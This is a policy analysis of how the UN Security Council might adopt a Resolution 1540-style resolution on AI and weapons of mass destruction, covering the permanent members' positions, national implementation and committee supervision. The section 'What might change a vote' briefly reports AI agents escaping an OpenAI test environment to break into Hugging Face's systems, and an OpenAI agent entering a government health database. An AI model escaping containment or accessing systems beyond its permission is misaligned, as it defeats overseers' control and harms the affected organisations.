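Switzerland proposed in 2004 that the Council treat the new duties as provisional and review them after a certain time. The sponsors put a two-year limit on the committee but not on the duties, and renewals have since extended the committee's term to twenty-eight years. Governments that remember this will not be reassured by a short-lived AI committee. Limiting the duties to, say, five years would be a more serious concession. It would have no drawback at adoption, but any permanent member could later end the whole mandate by vetoing its renewal, and some governments would put off passing a law that might soon be unnecessary. A compromise would let only the technical definitions expire and require a review of everything else.

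Funded assistance addresses the shortage of staff and expertise, which consultation alone cannot fix. Resolution 1540 only invited states to offer help, and by 2007 Japan and Pakistan thought its committee had reached the limit of the assistance it could provide. For AI, donors could pay for legal drafters and for a shared testing institute that small countries could use. The Council cannot raise this money itself, so the sponsors would need to collect pledges during the negotiations, before the vote. A few rich countries would have to pay every year, and they would want some say in how others wrote their laws.

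A promise of access to technology would probably win the most support from developing countries, and it would be the hardest for the United States to accept. India complained in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to countries that followed the rules. A general duty to share advanced AI could spread covered capabilities, and private companies own most of the models. The Council could make a narrower promise that states will not use the resolution to withhold models that lack a covered capability, and that they will give reasons when they refuse a licence. Other governments would value this promise because it would limit the sponsors' freedom to use the same controls for commercial or military advantage.

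Finally, the Council could commit itself to **a later treaty**. Algeria, Pakistan, New Zealand and Switzerland all wanted negotiations after Resolution 1540, which New Zealand called a "stopgap". The General Assembly adopted a convention on nuclear terrorism in April 2005, but negotiators had already been working on it for seven years, and no single treaty has replaced Resolution 1540. For AI, the resolution could name a forum and a starting date for negotiations, and end its duties for states that join a treaty with equally strict rules. The Council could adopt the resolution without waiting for these negotiations. However, reluctant governments could postpone their laws until the treaty was ready, and the permanent members would have to accept that a wider group might change the terms they had agreed.

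Working early with elected members, publishing a draft and pausing for six weeks would probably add three to six months to a negotiation as long as the one in 2004. After an attack with an AI-assisted weapon, the Council would probably not wait that long and might well act within days, as it did in 2001. That is a good reason to start consulting on a draft before there is enough support to pass it, so that after an attack the Council would have a text that most governments had already seen and tried to improve.

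## Whether the permanent members would agree

Any of the five permanent members could veto an AI resolution, however widely its sponsors consulted. None has announced how it would vote, because no draft exists. Their likely positions have to be inferred from what they have said about AI, how they have voted on similar subjects and how much each duty would burden them.

### Five meetings and no resolution

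Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that "We urgently need to shape the global governance of transformative technologies", according to the Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

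On 19 December 2024 the United States, then under President Biden, held a briefing on AI chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The United Nations described it as the signature event of the American presidency of the Council. Like the British meeting, it produced speeches but no agreed text. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* lists only one Council statement from those years, which Switzerland drafted in October 2024 on science, technology and innovation in general. Such statements need the consent of all fifteen members but create no legal duties.

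South Korea convened an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, and Guterres said it must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. The main written result was a joint statement that four members issued that December. France was the only permanent member among them.

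France's meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first on the dangers of the most capable models, and its invited speakers asked for much more than speakers at earlier meetings had. Amodei wanted an agreement against AI-made biological weapons. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license frontier AI. At an open debate on 24 November, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, according to Xinhua. Neither meeting led to a resolution.

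An informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report (2026) had recommended such a group to keep members working on the subject between debates. The group can give members a shared understanding of the technology, but it cannot adopt rules.

This record reflects difficulty agreeing on words, not a lack of interest. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. But even when the Council prepared a non-binding statement for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, its first on terrorism in five years, the talks were tense partly because of new language on technology, according to Global Issues.

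### The United States

The American position changed with the administration. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. That July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later he warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

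Trump was blunter, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, a day before the Council met, and saying he was "not going to stifle growth" in AI (Roytburg, 2026). He had already dismissed warnings that AI threatens human survival as a "hoax".

American votes have moved in the same direction. In December 2024 the United States supported the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. In late 2025 it joined Russia in voting against resolutions on the subject. One of that year's resolutions, 80/58, led to a three-day informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026). None of these resolutions is binding.

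These votes are imperfect evidence about a WMD resolution, because they concern military uses of AI, which a text on non-state actors would not cover. The speeches also attack global governance of AI, whereas Resolution 1540 leaves each government to write and enforce its own laws. A Republican administration proposed Resolution 1540, and Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. An American official could therefore support a narrow text as non-proliferation policy without accepting global governance of AI, especially if the title did not mention AI governance.

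### China

China argues for governing AI through the UN as consistently as the United States now argues against it. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council that countries urgently needed to reach a consensus on the subject (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated in November 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers" (People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). The barriers he meant surely include American export controls on advanced chips.

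Fu came closest to the subject of a WMD resolution at the French meeting. 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for firm action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal groups. He also encouraged open-source development and criticised exclusive "small circles" of countries. China Daily (2026) reported that in March he had praised the 1540 Committee's work on keeping WMD from non-state actors.

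China could reasonably favour UN governance of AI and still prefer that the General Assembly, rather than the Security Council, make the rules. Its position attracts more support in the Assembly, whose resolutions would not bind Chinese companies. Fu's statement asked for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance, and most of them have no vote in the Council. China has also sponsored a separate intergovernmental body for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai.

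### Russia

Russia's position leaves less room for agreement. At the French meeting, its deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant first of all keeping humans in control of what it does, that each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported these remarks in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

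Resolution 1540 comes close to meeting these conditions. States implement it through their own laws, and Russia co-sponsored it. But a common testing standard would take decisions away from national governments, and a committee that relied on evaluations by companies or independent institutes would no longer be purely intergovernmental. Russia has few frontier developers to protect, so it would resist on principle and for bargaining advantage more than to spare them the burden of compliance.

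### France and the United Kingdom

France has gone furthest in asking for rules. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the September 2026 meeting, said that the ability to understand, assess and control AI must keep pace with its capabilities. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and supervision, and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. The British foreign secretary spoke mainly about governments' duties to their own citizens. He said governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents, because countries will get the full benefits of AI only with regulation.

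According to 尚 and 谭, neither minister asked the Council to bind other states. France and Britain are still the most natural sponsors of a resolution. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, and neither would bear much new cost. French developers must already comply with the EU's AI Act, and Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models, including for their ability to help with chemical and biological weapons.

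### The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

Two days after the French meeting, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. According to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would use "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

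The published terms commit the two governments only to a means of communication and a dialogue, which is less than the arrangement's name suggests. They do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either side to test a model. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. In preparatory talks, the United States had proposed greater transparency and a mechanism for notifying each other of significant AI incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces is separate from the arrangement.

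Reports of the agreement also mention neither WMD nor non-state actors. If an American company found that a customer in a third country had used its model to work on a pathogen, US officials could use the channel to contact their Chinese counterparts, but they would not have to. The third country's government would not be part of the channel.

The arrangement would help a Council resolution mainly by giving the United States and China a place to bargain. In 2004 the permanent members negotiated the text of Resolution 1540 in private for months before anyone else saw it, and the two countries now have a regular occasion to do the same for AI. If they agreed there on what counts as a serious attempt at misuse, the Council could adopt their definition. They might just as easily decide that a private channel is enough. Roytburg notes that neither country joined the leaders of more than 20 mostly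 European countries in calling for binding safety measures.

### What the vote of November 2022 suggests

The permanent members have recently been deeply divided over biological weapons, where AI matters most. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was helping Ukraine run military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. Russia lodged a complaint under Article VI of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which allows a party to bring a suspected breach before the Council, and asked the Council to set up a commission of all fifteen members to investigate.

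The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft; the United States, Britain and France opposed it; and all ten elected members abstained. The draft received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

On 30 November the same fifteen members unanimously renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate in Resolution 2663, although the war in Ukraine was no less bitter than it had been four weeks earlier, when they voted on Russia's draft. The outcomes differed because Russia's draft accused a permanent member and would have sent investigators to examine its activities, whereas Resolution 2663 concerned non-state actors and left each government in charge of its own territory.

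Two later Russian vetoes, both of texts about what states do, fit the same pattern. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea over its nuclear and missile programmes. The following month it vetoed an American and Japanese draft on keeping WMD out of outer space.

An AI resolution limited to non-state actors is therefore the kind of WMD text that the permanent members can still agree on. Resolution 2663 is weaker evidence that they would agree to new duties, because it mostly continued an existing arrangement. The November draft also shows how negotiations could go wrong. Russia could use a resolution on AI and biology to demand a paragraph on foreign-funded laboratories, and the United States would probably veto any text that contained one.

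### Who would pay for the duties

Resolution 1540 placed little burden on the five permanent members, which negotiated it. It did not restrict their own weapons programmes, and they already had most of the export controls and security rules it required. The burden fell mainly on governments that had to create these controls and rules from scratch.

The part of an AI resolution that deals with terrorists and smugglers would also place little burden on the permanent members. Duties on developers would instead fall mainly on the United States and China, because most of the companies with models capable enough to matter are American or Chinese. A ministry in Malawi could comply with a testing rule by reporting that nobody in the country trains such models. The United States and China would have to impose delays and costs on firms they regard as national assets, while each suspected the other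 of enforcing the rule less strictly. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the two as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

Excluding state programmes would also do less to win the permanent members' agreement than it did in 2004. Nuclear warheads stay in government hands, but armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models that private companies train. Obligations on those companies can therefore reveal or restrict capabilities that the state wants for itself. The United States would not want foreign officials to see the results of dangerous-capability tests on a model that the Pentagon also uses, and China would not want them to see such results from its own developers.

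Open-weight models also divide the United States and China. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of theirs, which has won them users around the world. A rule against publishing models with a covered capability would leave the American developers' business largely unaffected but block the main way Chinese firms compete abroad. China could present its veto as a defence of developing countries, which can download these models for free.

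A duty to guard weights and check customers has the opposite effect. It falls mainly on companies that keep their models closed, since there is nothing to guard once the weights are public. The United States would be regulating its own companies while Chinese ones escaped the duty. Pairing the two rules would spread the burden more fairly, but each government would have to accept the rule it likes least.

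The American side is not united behind closed models either. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. Xinhua reports that at the French meeting Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, argued that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was itself a danger. Any American government that supported limits on publishing models would face opposition from start-ups and researchers at home, as well as from Beijing.

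### Which duties each member could accept

The estimates below are based on these statements and interests. No permanent member has taken a position on including any of the duties in a Council resolution.

| Duty | United States | China | Russia | France and the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state support for non-state actors seeking AI help towards WMD | Could accept | Could accept | Could accept | Would support |
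| A crime of using or supplying AI for that purpose | Could accept | Could accept | Could accept | Would support |
| Screening of DNA orders | Could accept | Could accept with a promise on peaceful trade | Could accept under national rules | Would support |
| Securing unreleased weights | Could accept if national law sets the standard | The same | The same | Would support |
| Reporting serious attempts at misuse to other governments | Prefers a direct channel with China | Prefers a direct channel with the United States | Would resist | Would support |
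| Tests before release, to a common standard | Would veto | Could accept tests under national rules, would veto foreign access to models | Would veto outside assessment | Would support |
| Limits on publishing weights | Would probably veto | Would veto | Might abstain | Britain might support, France would hesitate |
| Inspections by an international body | Would veto | Would veto | Would veto | Might support for companies, not for their own military work |

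The top two rows describe a resolution that could pass now if the United States wanted it. Every permanent member has said that terrorists should not have such weapons, and the two duties mostly restate paragraphs 1 and 2 of Resolution 1540. But a government needs a reason to spend months negotiating a text that changes little, and none of the five has shown much sign of having one.

Of the duties that would make a difference, screening DNA orders is the one the permanent members are most likely to accept. It would regulate a small industry, place no duties on AI companies and require no one to reveal a model. The American plan that promoted open weights also called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The United States would be asking other countries to adopt something close to its own policy, as it did with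 Resolution 1540 in 2004. China would probably want a promise that the rule would not become a pretext for refusing to sell laboratory equipment to developing countries.

Whether both powers would accept a duty to secure model weights is less certain. Both want to protect their most advanced models from theft, whether by terrorists or by a rival's intelligence service. Each could accept a general duty of "appropriate effective" protection, but neither would let a committee check how well its companies meet it, because a report on weaknesses in a frontier model's security would be very useful to the other.

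The permanent members would most clearly disagree about requiring tests before release. China, which already requires security assessments of some AI services, could accept a duty to test under national rules. If the Trump administration supported such a duty, however, it would be asking the Council to impose a requirement on American companies that it has not asked Congress to impose. A weaker text that required each state to have "a policy" on testing would probably pass, but it would achieve almost nothing.

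A member that dislikes a duty can also abstain. Russia might abstain on limits to open weights, since few Russian companies would be hurt by them. The United States and China are less likely to abstain on duties that bind their own leading companies. They would rarely need to cast a veto, because sponsors usually drop a paragraph once a permanent member has said privately that it would vote against it.

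### How far to trust the pessimists

The NYU Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members agree too little to create a new AI body or agenda item, and that the Council mostly lacks the political will to adapt its machinery. It therefore recommends using existing tools, such as regular briefings on AI and closer attention to AI in crises already on the Council's agenda. It expects less resistance to using AI in conflict prevention and peacekeeping than to regulating military AI.

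The judgement is sound for AI in armed conflict, where the permanent members would be regulating themselves. A resolution on non-state actors and WMD would mostly avoid that subject, and the 1540 Committee could supervise it, so no new body would be needed. The expert group that met in November shows that members can start something new if it is informal enough, although the group falls well short of the kind of body the Center had in mind.

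The Center may even be too hopeful about duties on developers. It says briefings and expertise could help fill gaps, but the United States is not refusing for lack of briefings. Kratsios heard Bengio, Altman and Amodei describe the dangers at the same meeting and still said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

### What might change a vote

Serious incidents have helped put AI on the Council's agenda but have not so far moved Washington towards binding rules. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the French meeting, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Neither incident, however, involved weapons or killed anyone.

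After a deadly attack by a group that had used AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, the precedent of Resolution 1373 suggests that the Council could adopt a criminal prohibition within weeks, and perhaps a duty to screen DNA orders. Agreement on duties for developers would depend on which model the attackers had used. If it was a Chinese open-weight model, the United States might demand limits on publishing such models, and China would suspect an attempt to cripple its industry. If it was an American model with weak safeguards, the positions could reverse. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, investigators might never establish which one it was, and each government could blame the other's companies.

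New American law could matter nearly as much as an attack. Governments rarely object to an international duty that they already meet at home, and they often want their competitors to have the same duty. If Congress required developers to test whether their models could help someone build WMD, American companies would have a reason to want the same rule in China, and a future administration could propose it to the Council as Bush proposed Resolution 1540. China, which supports UN governance, would then have to decide whether to accept a rule written by the United States.

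## From instant adoption to slow national law

A Chapter VII duty binds governments from the day the Council votes, but companies, laboratories and customs officers do not have to do anything differently until national law changes. States have been changing their laws to comply with Resolution 1540 for more than twenty years and still have not finished.

### The steps between the vote and a working control

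Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 requires states to control exports of dangerous pathogens, among other things. The foreign ministry receives the resolution, but it rarely has authority over laboratories or ports, so it must first find another ministry to take on the work. The Stimson Center notes that trade, finance, science and health officials may each be responsible for part of it. It cites a survey that reached the national contact points of 105 states. Only 34 replied, and many had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role.

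Governments that support the resolution can also be slow to implement it. UNODA reports that officials from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions attended a workshop in April 2026 on the country's draft action plan for Resolution 1540, the second such workshop since August 2025. A Costa Rican ambassador chaired the 1540 Committee in 2008 and 2009, so hostility to the resolution is unlikely to explain why the plan is unfinished. Such plans are voluntary, though, and a country can pass laws without one.

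Government lawyers then have to work out what existing law already covers. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) found that many criminal codes punish only terrorist activities or require proof of terrorist intent, whereas Resolution 1540 also covers smugglers motivated only by money. Some constitutions automatically turn treaties into domestic law, but this rarely solves the problem because the weapons treaties deal mainly with states' obligations to each other, and a court needs a statute that sets a penalty for individuals.

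The bill next waits for parliamentary time, and an election can send it back to the beginning. If it passes, ministers must choose an agency, pay for it and publish a list of the items that need a licence. Many governments have passed the law without completing these steps. The 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016), a background paper for that year's review, counted 137 states with export control laws for nuclear items but only 94 with a nuclear control list, so at least 43 had a law but no list.

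The agency must then license exporters, inspect laboratories and train customs officers. Prosecution comes last and often needs evidence from abroad. In March 2026, according to UNODA, Southeast Asian officials met in Manila to explore how their regional treaty on legal assistance could help them investigate and prosecute export offences.

### First reports

Resolution 1540 first required states only to report what they had done or planned to do. According to the Arms Control Association, 54 countries, or 28% of the UN's members at the time, met the deadline of 28 October 2004. The number had reached 86 by 5 December, according to UN Security Council records, and the chairman of the 1540 Committee then sent reminders. By April 2006, 129 states had reported, according to the committee's figures. The total reached 168 in 2011 and 176 in 2016.

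By March 2026, 185 states had reported to the 1540 Committee, according to Security Council Report. Eight states have never reported. The Committee wrote to these eight in June 2024, and its chair met several of them that year, according to the *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). None had sent a report by August 2025.

The total somewhat overstates how well states have reported, because a state counts even if its only report is twenty years old. By April 2016, 61 states had reported just once, and 78% of all reports sent by then dated from 2004 to 2008. Liberia's most recent report is from 2013.

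### What the comprehensive reviews counted

The 1540 Committee's experts record each state's laws in a matrix, a standard table that had 382 fields in 2011. One field might show whether a law forbids private persons to make a biological weapon, and another whether it sets a penalty. The Committee treated 313 of the fields as directly about implementation. The average state had a measure in 93 of those (about 30%) in 2008 and in 128 (about 41%) by 2011.

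The 2009 review found that states had done least on biological weapons, means of delivery, control lists, access to related materials and financing. By 2016, recorded measures had grown by another 7%, a much slower rise than between 2008 and 2011. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) notes that progress differed considerably by weapon, region and type of measure. By 2022, the experts had recorded 61% of possible measures worldwide for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022), the small UN office that serves the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The shares for 2008 and 2011 may be based on different fields, so they are only roughly comparable with those for 2022.

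The Committee's 2011 and 2016 reports give the number of states with each kind of law. The first row of the table covers a prohibition under paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, and the other rows cover controls under paragraph 3.

| Law on | Years | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the weapon | 2008 → 2011 | 97 → 115 | 105 → 135 | 86 → 112 |
| Accounting for materials | 2008 → 2011 | 154 → 164 | 64 → 96 | 38 → 61 |
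| Physical protection of materials | 2008 → 2011 | 61 → 74 | 37 → 53 | 39 → 46 |
| Export controls | 2011 → 2016 | 116 → 137 | 124 → 130 | 113 → 103 |
| Control list | 2011 → 2016 | 79 → 94 | 85 → 108 | 72 → 77 |

Prohibitions have generally spread faster than controls, as one would expect, since a prohibition needs only one statute, not the staff that a control requires. Nuclear accounting is the exception because most states had already promised to account for nuclear material in safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they had a law before the Council asked for one. Even so, only 73 of the 164 states had a penalty for breaking the rules on accounting in production.

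Biology, where AI matters most, has the weakest controls. In 2011, only 46 states had laws requiring physical protection of biological materials, 47 regulated genetic engineering work with them, and 32 required reliability checks on the people who handle them. By 2016, twelve years after the Council's vote, 116 of 193 states specifically banned private persons from possessing biological weapons. When the Council endorsed the 2016 review, the United Nations reported more laws but a lack of progress on securing materials.

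All of these figures count laws on the books. A matrix entry for enforcement generally means that a law provides a penalty, whether or not anyone has investigated a case under it. The matrix records a statute that officials have forgotten the same way as one they apply every week, even if the state has described it accurately.

Some of the change in the numbers also comes from how laws were counted rather than from changes in the laws themselves. Between 2008 and 2011, the number of states with at least one penalty for the prohibited activities rose from 63 to 166. A hundred parliaments probably did not pass new laws in three years, and the 1540 Committee says that many states relied on existing anti-terrorism legislation. Between 2011 and 2016, the recorded number of states with biological export laws fell by ten. Few governments repeal such laws, so the experts who rechecked every state's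 matrix between 2014 and 2016 probably removed entries they found unjustified.

Resolution 1540 did not cause every new law. A 1540 Committee paper for the 2009 review plotted the number of relevant laws that states passed each year from 1970. The number jumped in 2003, the year before the resolution, and peaked in 2005. The peak is consistent with the resolution having sped up legislation, but the earlier jump suggests that the response to the September 11 attacks was already producing such laws.

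### Why some states move faster than others

The most common explanation for slow implementation is lack of capacity. Security Council Report (2010) found that it was still delaying implementation in many states, even though criticism of the resolution had waned. The 2022 review gave much the same reasons, which Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2025) lists as shortages of money, technical expertise, legal frameworks and the ability to carry out the duties. The reporting record is consistent with this explanation, as 13 of the 17 states that had not reported by April 2016 were in Africa.

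States with less at stake may also do less to implement the resolution. The 1540 Committee found in 2016 that the more a region uses nuclear energy, the more of the nuclear duties its states have carried out. One region had over 600 nuclear facilities and another had four. This correlation may exist because countries with many reactors have more reason to fear theft, or because they already employ nuclear regulators who can draft the rules. The data cannot separate the two explanations. A government with no reactors and few laboratories can agree that nuclear terrorism is a grave danger and still doubt that it will start on its own territory.

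Governments with few lawyers also have to choose which duties to carry out first. They face overlapping demands from treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups, and the Stimson Center notes that Resolution 1540 gives all its own duties equal weight. The Committee's experts have no mandate to tell a state which risk to deal with first, so states tend to begin with what they already care about or where a donor offers help. Stimson considers assistance that also brings development benefits promising. For example, a border post that catches smuggled pathogens can also collect customs revenue, which gives a finance minister a reason to pay for it.

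Outside help has been modest. In June 2025 the 1540 Committee had 33 requests on file from 24 states seeking to be matched with a donor. Only four new requests arrived in 2024, and none in the first seven months of 2025. This does not necessarily mean that states need little help, since an overstretched ministry may have no one to write a request.

All of these obstacles would be worse for an AI duty, because fewer governments employ people who understand AI models than people who understand pathogens. Countries with no AI developers would also doubt the threat more, and they would be right to think that their own companies were not the problem.

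### How long a treaty takes

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fair comparison because it is one of the most successful arms control treaties. Diplomats negotiated it through the 1980s and agreed the text in 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It entered into force in April 1997 with 87 parties and reached 192 parties in October 2015, almost 23 years after opening for signature. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

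Resolution 1540 bound all 191 UN members of the time, including those three, seven months after President Bush proposed it. The Council can create an obligation much faster than treaty negotiations can.

Resolution 1540 saved years of waiting for ratifications, but states still needed many more years to write their national laws, which reduced its advantage over a treaty. By 2016, 161 states had a legal framework against non-state actors making chemical weapons, 12 years after the resolution and 23 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Both contributed to this total, because the convention also obliges its parties to pass criminal laws, and many of the laws in the 1540 Committee's matrix came from that obligation.

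Comparing the biological and chemical weapons conventions suggests that a treaty's institutions matter more than its age. Both call for national measures, and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, more than twenty years longer than the chemical one. Yet in 2011, fewer states had a law against making biological weapons (112) than against making chemical weapons (135). The chemical convention has an inspectorate, restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and has an organisation that helps members draft legislation. The biological convention has only a small support office. A Council resolution on AI that relied on a committee like Resolution 1540's would resemble the biological model more than the chemical one.

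### Ten states and nearly every frontier model

Counting states could make an AI resolution look much less effective than it was. Suppose ten states host all the leading AI developers, and within two years those ten pass laws requiring tests before release and protection of model weights, while the other 183 do nothing. By the Committee's usual method, about 5% of the UN's members (10 of 193) have acted, even though their laws cover nearly every frontier model.

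They also protect people outside the ten states, as long as the models stay closed. When someone in any of the other 183 countries asks a closed model for help with a pathogen, the question goes to the developer's own service, where the developer's filters apply. A law in the user's country would add little protection.

The example also shows that coverage depends heavily on which states legislate. If one of the ten does not, the share of states with such laws falls only from 5.2% to 4.7%, but if that state is the United States, most of the world's strongest models fall outside the rules. For pathogens and chemicals, the number of states is a better guide to coverage, because many countries have laboratories or plants that hold dangerous materials.

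The conclusion is the opposite for open-weight models. If one of the ten developers publishes the weights of a model with a covered capability a month before the new law takes effect, users can download it and remove its safeguards. The law of the ten states still governs the developer's next model, but control of the published one depends on the law wherever somebody can host or modify it, which may be any of the 193 states.

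If states banned hosting such models as quickly as they banned private possession of biological weapons, 116 would have a law after twelve years and 77 would not. A person who wanted to rent a server would need only one of those 77. Even if all but ten states eventually legislated, hosting in those ten could cause most of the harm from open models and undo much of the benefit of the other states' laws. For closed models, the first ten laws provide most of the benefit.

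This overstates the danger in one respect. Many of the 77 states would have no data centre able to run a large model, and the biggest cloud companies have their headquarters in a few countries, whose laws could apply to the companies' operations abroad. It also understates the danger, because a model small enough to run on a home computer doesn't need a data centre, so prevention would depend on controls on DNA orders and laboratory materials.

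Foreign hosting weakens the ten-state result for closed models too. A developer in one of the ten states may keep its weights on rented servers in an eleventh. The home state can order the company to encrypt the weights and vet its staff, but it cannot send its police to guard the building or arrest a technician who copies them, so the eleventh state needs its own law and officials who can enforce it.

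### Whether a slow duty can keep up

AI capabilities change far faster than Resolution 1540 changed national law. OpenAI and Anthropic went from offering reassurance about weapons risks to adopting precautionary safeguards in about eighteen months. Even a capable legislature takes longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028. A country that took from 2027 to 2037 to draft a testing law would probably enact tests for models no longer in use.

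But some duties go out of date faster than others. A law against helping someone build a biological weapon with AI does not depend on which models exist, so even if it passes ten years late, it is fully useful from then on. The same is largely true of DNA screening if a regulator can update the method. Parliaments could likewise leave computing thresholds and test standards to regulations that an agency can change without another bill.

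Sponsors could also shorten the delay by publishing model laws for several legal systems before the vote, when lawyers in small ministries would get the most use from them. Under Resolution 1540 this help came late. Outside groups such as the London-based VERTIC wrote legislative toolkits for states, but the 1540 Committee was still working in 2025 on a pilot project to offer governments examples of other states' laws. AI may also help a little. UNODA is looking for partners and money for a proposed AI tool that would help national authorities recognise controlled items and spot proliferation risks.

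A staged timetable would make the best use of scarce officials. The Council could give states that host leading developers or large data centres twelve months to act on testing and security, and give the rest several years to enact the criminal offence and the screening rule. But the United States and China would face the earlier deadline, and they are the two states most able to keep it out of the text. If the host states were willing to move that fast, they could agree on common rules without the Council. The resolution would then matter most for the laws of the other 183 states, and if those laws came as slowly as those under Resolution 1540, many would not be in place until the late 2030s.

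## Supervision without verification

The UN gets most of its information about national laws under Resolution 1540 from the governments that have to pass them. The 1540 Committee collects and organises this information and offers help with the gaps. It does not carry out verification, meaning an outside check that a state does what it has promised or reported. If the Council asked the same committee to supervise an AI resolution, this method would suit some duties but be almost useless for others.

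### How the 1540 Committee works

The Committee starts with national reports. It says it had received 539 by August 2025, counting first reports and later additions. That averages about three per reporting state over 21 years. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025. Even the early record is uncertain. The International Peace Institute (2012) counted 59 states that met the first deadline, while the Arms Control Association counted 54.

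According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the Group of Experts fills in each state's matrix from the reports and other official government information. The Committee sends the draft to the state for comment, approves it once the state agrees with the contents, and publishes it only with the state's consent. An "X" means that the experts found evidence of a relevant measure, which may fall short of what the resolution requires. A question mark means that the law a state cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means that there was too little information, so the state may have an adequate law or none. The Committee says the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance".

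The Committee also visits states, but only by invitation. It visited five countries in the period covered by its statement (1540 Committee, 2024). *China Hosts Visit by Security Council’s 1540 Committee, 23 to 24 October*, from the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), describes a typical visit, in which the chair, one other Committee member and three experts spent two days discussing implementation and China's next steps. In 2024 the Committee wrote to all UN members to ask whether they planned to invite it.

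The need for consensus affects the experts' daily work as well as the Committee's formal decisions. According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the experts' proposals go ahead only if none of the fifteen members objects. In 2022 the United States complained that no other Council subsidiary body worked under "such self-defeating constraints", while Russia wanted the experts to act under the Committee's strict direction. According to the Stimson Center, the experts also have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted.

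The Committee also has little money. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) puts the approved 2025 budget for supporting the Committee at $3,465,900. For 2026 the Secretary-General proposed $3,435,300, with five support staff instead of six and fewer outreach and training activities. The proposed budget is about $17,800 per UN member state. CTED, the Council's counter-terrorism directorate, which does assess countries on site, had nearly four times as much in 2025.

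### What it leaves unchecked, and why

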